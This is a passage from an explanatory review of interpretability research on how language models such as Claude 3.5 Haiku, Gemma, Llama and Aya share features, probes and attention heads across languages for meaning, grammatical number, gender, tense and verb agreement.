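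Anthropic concludes that the model has a richer understanding later in the context, which may slightly overstate the result. A feature for chemistry could stay active through a whole paragraph on chemistry and make the last sentences more alike, even if the model understood none of them especially well. The test also holds sentence length constant, so it doesn't show how much of the original rise comes from context, and accidental activity could still account for part of it. Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings like a colleague's preliminary experiments, described at a lab meeting.

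Text length could also affect the comparison between Haiku and 18L. Length alone shouldn't create a gap if both models read the same paragraphs, but a more capable model may gain more from extra context. The gap would then depend on paragraph length, and a test with single sentences might give a factor smaller than two.

### Whether size explains the difference

Haiku and 18L differ in much more than size, and comparing only these two models can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Finetuning, for example, could widen or narrow the gap in their shared fractions. Training an assistant on conversations in many languages might lead it to represent those languages more similarly, while training it mainly on English conversations might add features that respond only to English.

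The training text is a more serious alternative explanation. If Haiku was trained on more Chinese than 18L, it would have had more opportunity to connect Chinese words with concepts it also uses in English. This would exaggerate the effect of size and produce the largest gains in pairs that include Chinese, which is where Lindsey and colleagues found them. If 18L had the more balanced mixture of languages, the true effect of size would be larger than it appears. Harrasse and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by training models on language mixtures they chose.

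The difference between the dictionaries probably biases the comparison in both directions. A larger dictionary is more likely to split one feature into several narrow ones, which lowers the measured overlap. Haiku's dictionary is larger, so this splitting would make the gap between the models look smaller than it is.

On the other hand, a smaller dictionary will tend to leave out what is rare in its training text. If that text contained little Chinese, the 18L dictionary might have a feature for "this is Chinese" but few for the ideas that Chinese text expresses. Its score on the Chinese pairs would then be low even if the model itself shared many features across languages, and the gap would look larger than it is. The lower reconstruction error for 18L is some evidence against this, provided that Lindsey and colleagues used the largest dictionary, but it is weak evidence about any one language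 because it is an average.

Haiku has more features active on each token than 18L, but this should have a limited effect on accidental matches because a typical feature is about equally rare in both models. With the largest dictionaries, about 8 in every million features are active on a given token in Haiku, and about 9 in every million in 18L. This is only a rough check, because a few very common features can produce much of the accidental overlap, but the separate baselines should show any large imbalance.

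English, French and Chinese are all common in written text, so the scores probably overstate how much Claude shares across the dozens of languages it can write. The effect of this choice of languages on the gap between the two models is less clear, because a less common language might show a larger gap if only Haiku has learned it well, or a small one if neither model has. Both pairs without a common alphabet include Chinese, so the finding about alphabets could also reflect grammar, vocabulary or the amount of Chinese in the training text.

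The machine translations probably also raise both models' scores. A translation made by a language model may follow the structure of the original more closely than an independent text would, and the French and Chinese versions both inherit that structure. The effect might be slightly larger for Haiku, since the translations come from Claude and may resemble text that Anthropic used to finetune Haiku. Mistakes in the translations would lower the scores.

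The gap between Haiku and 18L is much larger for pairs that include Chinese than for English and French. A flaw that raised Haiku's score equally for every pair couldn't explain that difference, but a combination of greater capability, more Chinese training text and better coverage of Chinese in the dictionary could. The evidence that Haiku shares more than 18L on this measure is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that its size is the reason is much weaker. To test whether size is the reason, researchers would need several models of different sizes trained on the same text, with dictionaries made in the same way.

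### The same measure on open models

Anthropic's follow-up examined text length and did not add a third model size. More recently, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) applied the same measure, intersection over union (also known as the Jaccard index), to models whose weights are public. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, Karne used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a benchmark of professional translations, along with reworded versions. The sparse autoencoders had 16,384 features per layer, and Karne recorded only the features active at the last token of each sentence.

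An English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it differ in language, alphabet and phrasing, but their overlap averaged 0.39 across the model's 62 layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap peaked at 0.57 somewhat before the middle of the model and then declined. This pattern is similar to the rise in the middle of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the model comes from another company and the dictionary is of a different kind.

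The peak of 0.57 doesn't mean that Gemma shares more than Claude, because the two measurements differ. Gemma's dictionary has 16,384 features per layer, which leaves less room to split concepts by language than the 30 million in total in Claude's. Gemma's score also uses only the last token of a sentence, while Claude's uses everything active in a paragraph. When Karne averaged over all the tokens instead, the comparisons came out in the same order but were not cleanly separated from their baselines. Lindsey and colleagues also pool over many tokens, which is another reason to read their scores alongside the baselines.

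Unlike the Claude measurement, Karne's experiment also compared English sentences with English rewordings of them. Their overlap averaged 0.63, so even sentences with the same meaning in the same language fall well short of a perfect score of 1. With 0.63 as the reference point, the 0.39 overlap between English and Russian looks more impressive.

Karne can also partly separate the effect of script from that of language, because Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The same Serbian sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.73, while Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic, had an average overlap of 0.50. Changing the language therefore reduced overlap more than changing the script, even though Serbian and Russian are related. If Claude behaves similarly, script may not be the main reason Haiku's advantage is largest with Chinese. The comparison is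 imperfect because one Serbian script converts letter by letter into the other, and Chinese has no such correspondence with English.

Professional translators produced both the Serbian and the Russian originals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the Russian rewordings, but native speakers checked them and accepted about 91% without changes. Substantial overlap therefore doesn't seem to depend on the translations coming from a language model.

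Karne found the same general pattern in Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A model with 1 billion parameters is evidently large enough to share features across languages, but this does not show how much more larger models share.

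## Shared features for number, gender and tense in Llama 3 and Aya

Counting the features that a paragraph shares with its translation doesn't show what those features represent. A narrower question is whether a model uses the same feature to represent a grammatical property in different languages, such as the plural in English "students" and German "Frauen" (women), which differ in meaning and ending.

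Grammatical categories are a harder test of feature sharing than the opposite of "small", because they don't match neatly across languages. Finnish has many more cases than German, and the word for "moon" is masculine in German (*der Mond*) but feminine in French (*la lune*). A model could still use one feature for masculine gender in both languages, but it would need language-specific information to activate that feature for the right words.

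Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared grammatical features in two open 8-billion-parameter models. More than 90% of the training text for Meta's Llama-3-8B is English, while Aya-23-8B supports 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. If shared features depended on a balanced training mixture, we would expect Aya to have many more of them.

### Detecting a grammatical category with a probe

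The study started with sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which annotators marked the grammatical properties of each word. Brinkmann and colleagues kept the morphosyntactic concepts annotated in at least six languages. That left 14 values, such as plural and past tense, in six categories: case, gender, number, person, tense and polarity (negation).

For each value in each language, the researchers trained a separate probe. It takes the activations $\mathbf{x}_t$ at the end of layer 16, in the middle of the model, adds them up over all the tokens in a sentence, and computes a score called a logit:

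$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\sum_t \mathbf{x}_t + b$$

If $z$ is positive, the probe predicts that the sentence contains the concept. Training adjusts only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, not the language model. The French and Turkish probes for plural learn from different sentences, so nothing in their training pushes them towards the same features.

An accurate probe shows that the concept can be predicted from layer 16, but the information it uses need not be about grammar. For example, past-tense sentences often contain words like "yesterday". Longer sentences also give larger sums and are more likely to contain a dative noun or a negation, so a probe might rely partly on length.

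To find out which features each probe relies on, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on activations from the same layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text. Each autoencoder has eight times as many features as an activation has numbers, so Llama's has 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers.

The researchers tested the Llama dictionary by replacing the real activations with its reconstructions and measuring how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On their scale, 1 means nothing was lost, and 0 is as bad as setting the activations to zero. The dictionary scored 0.93 for English and French, 0.90 for German, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. The loss for Chinese is about two and a half times the loss for English. If the information missing from the reconstructions includes features specific to Chinese, the measured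 overlap between Chinese and other languages will be too high.

### Ranking features with attribution patching

The direct way to measure a component's influence is activation patching. This method uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs" and "The dog". Researchers run the model on the first input, but replace one feature's activity with its value from the second, and measure how much the output changes. This requires a separate run for every feature, which is slow for 32,768 features.

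Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $m$ is the quantity of interest and $\mathbf{a}$ is a component's activation, the estimated effect of the replacement is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m\,\big|_{\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}}\,\big(\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}-\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The first factor is the slope, or how fast $m$ changes with small changes in $\mathbf{a}$. The second is the difference between the component's activations on the two sentences. If a feature has an activation of 4 on "The dogs" and 0 on "The dog", and the plural score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect of the replacement is 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2. *AtP* (2024) explains that two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the slopes, are enough to estimate this effect for every component.

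The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change. When it doesn't, the estimate has an error, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces largely to the curvature of $m$. In one test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. For features from sparse autoencoders, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that the estimates are generally good but sometimes too low. Adding up the slopes at several points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients, improves them. Brinkmann and colleagues used this method with ten points.

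However, these errors should hardly matter for ranking features by their effect on a probe. The probe and the dictionary work on the same layer, and the probe only adds and multiplies. Inserting the dictionary's reconstruction into the probe's formula gives

$$z = \sum_i \big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i\big)\sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) + \text{terms with the constant and error parts}$$

The slope for feature $i$ is simply $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i$, however active the feature is. There is no curvature to cause an error.

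The same equation ranks a feature highly if the feature is active and its direction is strongly aligned with or opposed to the probe's weights. A weakness of this design is that it leaves out everything the model does after layer 16. Brinkmann and colleagues call these features causally relevant, by which they mean relevant to the probe's prediction. The features might not affect the text the model generates.

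### Which features the languages have in common

A few features account for most of the effect on each probe, and the many others have little effect. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore kept the 32 most influential features for each concept in each language, then compared the lists using intersection over union. Lists for the same concept in different languages overlapped by as much as 50% on this measure, which means they shared about 21 of their 32 features.

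The overlap tended to be larger for concepts found in more languages, such as number. For most concepts, several features were influential in nearly every language that marks the concept. Feature 22860, for example, was among the most influential for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The number of languages in which a feature was influential roughly followed a power law, with many features influential in only a few languages and a small number influential in many.

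One Llama feature responds to plural nouns. It is active on the English "students", the German "Frauen" (women), the Finnish "taiteilijat" (artists) and the Indonesian "lelaki-lelaki" (men). Indonesian forms this plural by repeating the word, so the feature can't be responding to a shared type of ending. Finnish was not one of the 23 languages with probes, which suggests that the feature responds to plurals even in languages that weren't used to find it. Another feature is active on past-tense verbs in English, German, Dutch and Finnish.

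Brinkmann and colleagues next tested how much the probes depended on the shared features. When they set to zero all the features that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Zeroing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

That quarter may owe some of its importance to how the researchers chose it. They ranked features by both the number of languages in which they were influential and the average strength of their effect. Removing a group selected partly for strong effects will do more damage. Comparing equally strong features that are influential in different numbers of languages could separate the role of strength from that of the number of languages.

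### Comparing the overlap with other concepts

Chance is too low a baseline for judging an overlap of 50%, because almost any real similarity would exceed it. Two random lists of 32 features from a dictionary of 32,768 would share an average of 32 × 32 / 32,768, or about 0.03, features. Even if only 1,000 features were ever active on these sentences, the lists would share about one feature, an overlap of less than 2%.

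The overlap between the feature lists for French masculine and German masculine is better compared with the overlap between lists for two different concepts. Some features, such as one for nouns, might help predict gender, number and case. If the lists for different concepts also overlapped by 50%, the overlap between languages would be weak evidence that they share features specific to gender.

Brinkmann and colleagues compared the multilingual features for different concepts and found a mean overlap of 13.9%, with a spread of 10.7 percentage points. This is far above chance, so some features serve several concepts, but it is well below the highest overlap between languages. The multilingual features therefore seem fairly specific to their concepts.

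The gap between 50% and 13.9% is less clear than it looks, because the first number is a maximum and the second is a mean. The overlap between languages is also measured on the top 32 features for each language, while the overlap between concepts is measured on features pooled from several languages. A closer comparison would measure how much the French list for masculine overlaps with the German list for masculine and with the German list for past tense.

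Masculine gender and singular number have a feature overlap of 40.6%, far higher than most pairs. The two often appear together in the same word form. The French pronoun *il* is both masculine and singular, and changing either property gives a different word, *elle* or *ils*. French adjectives also mark both properties, as in *petit*, *petite*, *petits* and *petites*. In German, articles and adjectives distinguish gender only in the singular, so a clearly masculine form is also evidence that the noun is singular.

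A feature for "masculine singular" would therefore be useful to both probes. This complicates the result for gender, since some of the shared features labelled "masculine" may combine gender and number. Feature 22860 could be one of them. It would still be a shared grammatical feature, but its label would describe only part of what it represents.

### Two languages are enough to count as multilingual

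The experiment that lowered accuracy to 61% treats a feature as multilingual if it is influential in at least two languages. Of the 23 languages, 15 are Indo-European, including five Romance languages and four Slavic ones. A feature influential only in Spanish and Portuguese would qualify, even though these languages have similar grammar and vocabulary. The experiment therefore shows that the probes rely on features useful in more than one language, but not that these features are universal.

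Feature 22860 and the test with the most multilingual quarter are more informative. Any 15 languages with gender from this list almost certainly include Arabic or Hebrew, which are not Indo-European.

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) trained tense probes on Llama-3.1-8B with sentences in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. Information about tense transferred most strongly between languages of the same family, so it was only partly common to all eight. An average over languages could hide this.

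The study also makes it less likely that probes for tense merely detect words like "yesterday". Tumurchuluun and colleagues made past, present and future versions of each sentence, with and without such adverbs, and their main results held without the adverbs. They then added noise to the model's input and restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the attention output around layer 16 was the most effective way to recover the correct tense. This supports Brinkmann and colleagues' decision to look for tense in the middle of the model, since the experiment measured the model's own prediction of the verb instead of a probe's score.

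### Changing the grammar of a translation

To test whether Llama uses the shared features when it writes, Brinkmann and colleagues changed one feature while the model translated sentences. The prompt contained two example translations followed by the sentence to translate. They worked with English, French, German and Turkish, and tried to make the translation masculine, singular or past tense. They left gender out for Turkish, which has no grammatical gender.

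They chose one feature for each concept by hand, preferring features whose activity was easy to interpret, and clamped it, meaning that they fixed its activity at a chosen value $c$. The new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The rest of the activation stays the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The value $c$ was a multiple of the highest activity observed for that feature in 20 million tokens of multilingual web text. At each step of the translation, the researchers changed only the last token position, because this helped prevent degenerate output.

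For each setting, they produced 64 translations with and without the intervention, then gave both versions to an unmodified model and checked whether the probe's prediction differed. The intervention could therefore affect the probe only by changing the translated text. This is a better test than applying the probe during the intervention, when changing the feature could alter the probe's score directly.

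Changing one feature often altered the grammar as intended, but for some concepts it often failed. Brinkmann and colleagues show the success rates in a bar chart without giving exact values. The failures are not surprising if a concept is spread over several features, as the lists of 32 suggest. Changing several features at once is the obvious remedy, but it can produce unexpected or degenerate text.

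The researchers also measured selectivity, the proportion of translation pairs in which none of the probes for other concepts changed their predictions. Interference was generally very rare. This is some evidence that the successful changes didn't come from general damage to the text, which would probably have affected several probes. However, an intervention that does nothing also counts as perfectly selective, so selectivity would be more useful if measured only on the translations whose grammar changed.

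In one example from Flores-101, a collection of aligned translations, Llama translated a French sentence about birds into Spanish as "Pocos los consideran dinosaurios" (few consider them dinosaurs), followed by the explanation that they have wings and can fly. With the singular feature clamped, the pronoun "los", the noun "dinosaurios" and the later verbs all became singular, as if the sentence were about one bird. These words still agreed with one another, while "pocos" and its verb "consideran" stayed plural.

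Clamping a feature for feminine gender while Llama translated from English into German changed "er" (he) to "sie" (she). It also changed the titles of two politicians, including Lee Hsien Loong, to their feminine forms. The resulting German is grammatical, but it gives both politicians the wrong gender. In the English translation of a Turkish sentence about television news, the past-tense feature changed "is showing" to "showed". The rest of the English changed too, with "the chimney of the plant" becoming "the reactor". A selectivity measure based on grammatical probes would not detect that last change.

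The researchers chose these examples, and other attempts failed or produced nonsense. They also had to tune the intervention's strength for particular concepts and languages. If the past-tense feature needs a different strength in Turkish than in French, the same direction may be present in both languages but less effective in one.

### From a probe's prediction to the model's own output

Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features that strongly affected a probe didn't similarly affect what the model wrote. They suggest that representing a concept in a text is different from using it to produce text. A model may use some features to represent a French noun as feminine when it processes a sentence, but others to choose the next article. The 50% overlap applies to the features that help a probe detect grammar. Since the researchers steered with only one feature per concept, they didn't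 measure how many of the features used for writing are shared.

The translation experiment fills part of this gap, but steering typically required values outside the range observed in ordinary text, so the features' effect at normal strength remains uncertain. At extreme values, the model might repeat the same token indefinitely. Simpler methods, such as adding the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, can also steer a model more precisely. This suggests that a single dictionary entry may not be the best description of a concept such as past tense, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that shared directions exist.

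Sparse autoencoders can find a concept only if the model represents it as a direction. This suits a yes-or-no property, such as whether a noun is plural, better than a property with many related values. Other researchers have found features arranged in circles. If a model represented a language's case system in a pattern like this, the autoencoder might split the pattern into pieces or miss part of it. The measured overlap between languages for case could then be too low, even if several languages shared the same underlying pattern.

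### Why a mostly English model looks like a multilingual one

The overlap was largely the same in Llama and Aya, with a few exceptions such as negation. Brinkmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of training text may matter more than the balance between languages. Less than a tenth of a very large corpus can contain a lot of French or Turkish. Once a model has learned English grammar well, it may need relatively little text to connect another language's plural endings to a feature it already has.

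They also suggest that a balanced mixture could have a disadvantage, because a model that sees many languages from the start might develop separate grammatical features for each and never merge them. This stronger idea predicts less sharing in Aya, but the overlap is similar in Llama and Aya, which doesn't really support it. Experiments that vary the training mixture while keeping the model the same can test it more directly.

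The two models could also have similar overlap but different concepts. If Llama represented French tense largely as English tense, both languages would activate the same features and the overlap would be high. Brinkmann and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that concepts in a model trained mostly on English are biased towards English in this way. Intersection over union can't distinguish such a concept from one that fits both languages equally well.

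Another possible explanation is that Aya's dictionary lacks features for Turkish or Korean grammar, because both models' dictionaries were learned from the same mostly English text. Such gaps would make Aya look more like Llama.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text in seven languages. It had a much lower reconstruction error than LLaMA Scope, an existing set of dictionaries trained mainly on English, so the choice of training text may matter. However, LLaMA Scope's representations are also highly sparse, which tends to increase the error, so the language of the text may not explain the whole difference. A dictionary trained on balanced text from Aya's 23 languages would show whether Aya has grammatical features that the English-heavy dictionary missed.

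## Verb agreement across 29 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues compared a grammatical category only between languages that mark it, but languages also differ in whether they mark a grammatical relation. A model writing Spanish has to match each verb to its subject, while a model writing Chinese doesn't, because Chinese verbs don't change form. So if sharing depends on what a language requires the model to compute, Spanish should share its mechanism for agreement with Finnish, where verbs also agree with their subjects, but not with Chinese.

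The relation in question is subject-verb agreement, in which the form of the verb depends on the subject's person (I, you, she) and number. Here is the present tense of "speak" in four languages:

| Subject | Spanish | English | Swedish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | hablo | speak | talar | 说 |
| you (one person) | hablas | speak | talar | 说 |
| he or she | habla | speaks | talar | 说 |
| we | hablamos | speak | talar | 说 |
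| you (several people) | habláis | speak | talar | 说 |
| they | hablan | speak | talar | 说 |

Spanish verbs have six agreement forms, English verbs have two, and Swedish and Chinese verbs have one each. Related languages can differ, since Swedish has lost agreement while Icelandic has kept it.

### Patching one attention head

To choose between "hablo" and "hablas", the model has to bring information about the subject to the position where it predicts the verb's ending. That is the job of attention heads. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, identified the important heads with activation patching, the method introduced earlier for features. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject. For the Spanish verb *meter* (to put), one such pair is:

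| Run | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Conjugación del verbo meter en presente: Tú met | es |
| Corrupted | Conjugación del verbo meter en presente: Yo met | o |

The researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt but replace one head's output with its output on the clean prompt. If the score for "es" rises even though the prompt says "Yo" (I), that head carries information about the subject. They repeat this for every head in every layer to get a grid of scores. The labels "clean" and "corrupted" are arbitrary, and the researchers also run each pair with the two prompts swapped.

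In an earlier study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched activations in Google's Gemma 2B on English and Spanish sentences with singular and plural subjects. The same attention head, the seventh in layer 13, had the largest effect in both languages. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along one direction. A neuron in the MLP of the same layer responds to that direction, promoting plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular forms when it is negative.

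Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model switched from predicting a singular Spanish verb to predicting a plural one, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. This is strong evidence that English and Spanish share a signal for number in this model. Both languages mark number on the verb, so the experiment leaves open what happens in a language that doesn't.

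### Two ways to measure recovery

Gidi and colleagues studied 29 languages in six models from five families: BLOOM-7B1, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Of the languages, 24 mark agreement in the contrasts tested, English marks it only in the third person singular, and Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not mark it.

The researchers needed one measure that works for every language and another that isolates the change of ending. The first, target-logit recovery, is the average increase in the score of the correct token when head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is patched:

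$$M_{\text{target}}(\ell,h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(L^{(i)}_{\text{patch}}[y_{\text{clean}}]-L^{(i)}_{\text{corr}}[y_{\text{clean}}]\Big)$$

Here $L^{(i)}[y]$ is the model's score for token $y$ on prompt pair $i$, $y_{\text{clean}}$ is the correct token for the clean prompt, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The subscripts refer to the corrupted run with and without the patch. This measure can be computed for Swedish, where both prompts have the same correct answer, because changing the subject can still slightly alter the score of that answer.

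The second measure, minimal-pair recovery, uses the difference $\Delta$ between the scores of the two competing endings, averaged over the prompts:

$$M_{\text{pair}}(\ell,h)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}}-\Delta_{\text{corr}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corr}}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. As an invented example, suppose "es" scores 4 points more than "o" after "Tú" and 2 points less after "Yo". If patching a head raises the difference from −2 to +1, the head recovers (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or half, of the contrast. A head that raises both endings by 3 points would have a target-logit recovery of 3 but a minimal-pair recovery of zero, because the difference between their scores doesn't change.

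Gidi and colleagues compared two languages by correlating their grids of scores within the same model and for the same contrast. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads have the same relative importance in both languages. They ignored the signs of the scores, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another still counts as similar. These correlations therefore measure whether the same heads matter, and can't be compared with the intersection over union of features in earlier sections.

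### Where agreement is shared

Among the languages with agreement, the average correlation on minimal-pair recovery was 0.59. It was positive for every contrast:

| Contrast | Spanish example | Average similarity in the two patching directions |
|---|---|---|
| I / you | hablo / hablas | 0.69 and 0.63 |
| I / he or she | hablo / habla | 0.60 and 0.64 |
| he or she / they | habla / hablan | 0.54 and 0.56 |
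| we / they | hablamos / hablan | 0.52 and 0.50 |

The standard deviation was 0.32, so the patterns were nearly identical in some comparisons and had little in common in others. The similarity extended beyond a few closely related languages, although 20 of the 24 languages are Indo-European. The other four are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish.

The same languages were less similar on target-logit recovery, and their scores varied more. Gidi and colleagues conclude that the part of the computation that selects the verb ending is the most strongly shared across languages. Predicting a suitable verb form in general seems to depend more on the language.

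Target-logit recovery also allows a comparison with the four languages that lack agreement. In all six models, languages with agreement resembled one another more than they resembled languages without it. The four languages without agreement didn't resemble one another much either. Gidi and colleagues plot these gaps but don't give the averages. Family relationships can't easily explain the pattern, because Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which lack agreement, are closely related to one another and to Icelandic, which has it.

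English allows a comparison within one language because it requires verb agreement in only some cases. When the contrast involved the third person singular, as in "speak" and "speaks", English became more similar to the languages with agreement. This happened in all six models, most strongly in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1. Differences in script, vocabulary or the amount of training text can't explain the change, because it occurs within English.

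However, the strength of the signal might explain the low scores. In Swedish, or in English when the subject changes from "I" to "you", both prompts require the same verb form. Patching then has little to recover, and the grid could mostly contain small effects specific to the prompts. Two such grids would correlate weakly even if the model handled both languages in the same way. Correlating the grids from two halves of the Swedish prompts would show how high a score is possible. Without that comparison, the low scores are good evidence that the agreement heads do less where there is no agreement, but weak evidence that the model uses different machinery in those languages.

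### Whether the shared heads attend to the same words

A model could use the same head for different purposes in two languages, so Gidi and colleagues also examined where the 20 most important heads attend as the model predicts the verb's ending. In languages with agreement, about 29% of their attention went to the subject pronoun on either measure of recovery, compared with 18% in languages without agreement. This fits the idea that the heads retrieve information about the subject when the verb depends on it.

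For heads that ranked among the top 20 in both of two languages, the researchers compared how attention was divided between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The average similarity was about 0.93, which they describe as exceptionally high. However, most of the attention goes to "everything else" in every group, so heads can score high without doing the same job. The average profiles of languages with and without agreement, which are supposed to differ, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 and a correlation of about 0.97. Averages are smoother than individual heads, so this isn't an exact baseline, but a score of 0.93 on three such broad categories is weak evidence that two heads do the same job.

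The prompts also limit how far these results extend. They resemble entries in a grammar book, and a model might complete them partly by recalling conjugation tables. Each prompt names the verb and states the subject pronoun, which Spanish speakers usually leave out. The prompts use this format because patching requires the two prompts to line up token by token. For the same reason, they include only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token.

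They also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and included a language for a given model only if at least 50 prompts remained. The two filters removed Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh from the study entirely. Analysing only correct answers makes sense for finding out how agreement works. But if models share less machinery in languages they handle badly, the average of 0.59 is too high to represent all the languages a model can write.

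In a smaller analysis, Gidi and colleagues compared five open models with versions finetuned to follow instructions and found no consistent change in similarity. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further finetuning and the 18-layer model did not, so this result makes finetuning a somewhat less likely explanation for Haiku's higher shared fraction. However, heads for verb agreement may respond differently from features for the content of a paragraph. In another, they examined a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model at eight points in its training, from 1,000 to 300,000 steps. Similarity tended to increase during training, so the shared heads were not fully in place from the start.

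### Moving a direction from one language to another

An attention head, unlike a feature, can carry several kinds of information at once, so evidence that a model uses the same head for Finnish and Spanish doesn't establish that the head writes the same information in both. But heads are part of the model itself, so a study of heads doesn't depend on how well a feature dictionary covers Finnish.

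Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided both problems by searching for directions without a dictionary. Their method, distributed alignment search, also starts with pairs of inputs. Let $\mathbf{b}$ be the model's activation at some position when it reads "The man near the cabinet", and $\mathbf{s}$ the activation at the same position for "The men near the cabinet". The intervention replaces the part of $\mathbf{b}$ that lies along a direction $\mathbf{a}$ with the corresponding part of $\mathbf{s}$:

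$$\mathbf{b}'=\mathbf{b}+\big(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{a}\big)\,\mathbf{a}$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{a}$ until this change makes the model predict "are" instead of "is". The researchers then apply the English direction to Italian sentences without further training. If it changes the model's prediction from "è" (is) to "sono" (are), the two languages share at least one causal direction for number.

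They tested two explicitly multilingual models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion), along with Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The study covered 15 languages: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Besides number agreement, they studied pronoun gender and a type of embedded question in which "what" stands for a missing object. Not every language suited all of these constructions.

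A search trained on labelled examples could find a direction that merely makes the model output certain words, so Boguraev and colleagues checked whether each direction also worked when the expected answers were unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", or when the sentence came from one of the other two constructions. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in both controls, in all four models. The agreement directions still transferred when "is" and "are" were replaced with "has" and "have", which the search had not used, so these directions can't just encode translations of "is" and "are". The result for embedded questions was weaker, and with new answer words, transfer often didn't significantly exceed the control with unrelated words.

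### More transfer between more similar languages

The transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev and colleagues measured the distance between two languages from a database of syntactic properties, then fitted a regression to see how well distance predicts transfer. The score for transfer combines the rise in the probability of the new answer with the fall in the probability of the old one. The last column below gives the change in this score when distance increases by one standard deviation. The ranges cover the three sentence positions at which the researchers intervened:

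| Construction | Example of a pair | Languages | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man near the cabinet *is* / The men near the cabinet *are* | 12 | −0.43 to −0.58 |
| Pronoun gender | James lied because *he* / Mary lied because *she* | 13 | −0.32 to −0.50 |
| Embedded question | I know that she saw *the* / I know what she saw *.* | 7 | −0.54 to −1.04 |

All nine effects were negative and highly significant, while model size had no significant effect of its own. Shared language family was a less reliable predictor. For number and gender, transfer was significantly higher within families than across all languages at some positions, but this was not the case for embedded questions.

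This doesn't prove that grammar is the cause, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and related words, and the study had too few languages to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because transfer between languages written in different scripts also exceeded the controls.

Some languages in mGPT acted as hubs, meaning that their directions tended to work well in other languages and other languages' directions tended to work well in them. The correlation between these two properties was 0.70 for number, 0.89 for gender and 0.44 for embedded questions. Hubs tended to be the languages most similar on average to the others in the study. Since 12 of the 15 languages are Indo-European, this pattern might reflect the sample as much as the model. The amount of training text in a language was only weakly related to its role as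 a hub for number and embedded questions, but the correlation for gender was 0.72. Boguraev and colleagues treat these correlations as only suggestive because each construction was tested in just 7 to 13 languages.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and a larger sample of 57 languages. In seven open models, it selected the 1% of units (individual numbers in the activations) that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Here too, languages with more similar syntax shared more of these units for subject-verb agreement.

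The importance of such units varies between models. In tests on 67 English constructions, setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The drop was about 21 points in Gemma but less than one point in DeepSeek. Single units can also be polysemantic, as single neurons can. The agreement with Boguraev and colleagues is still encouraging, because selecting units and training directions are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

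### A past tense that only English marks

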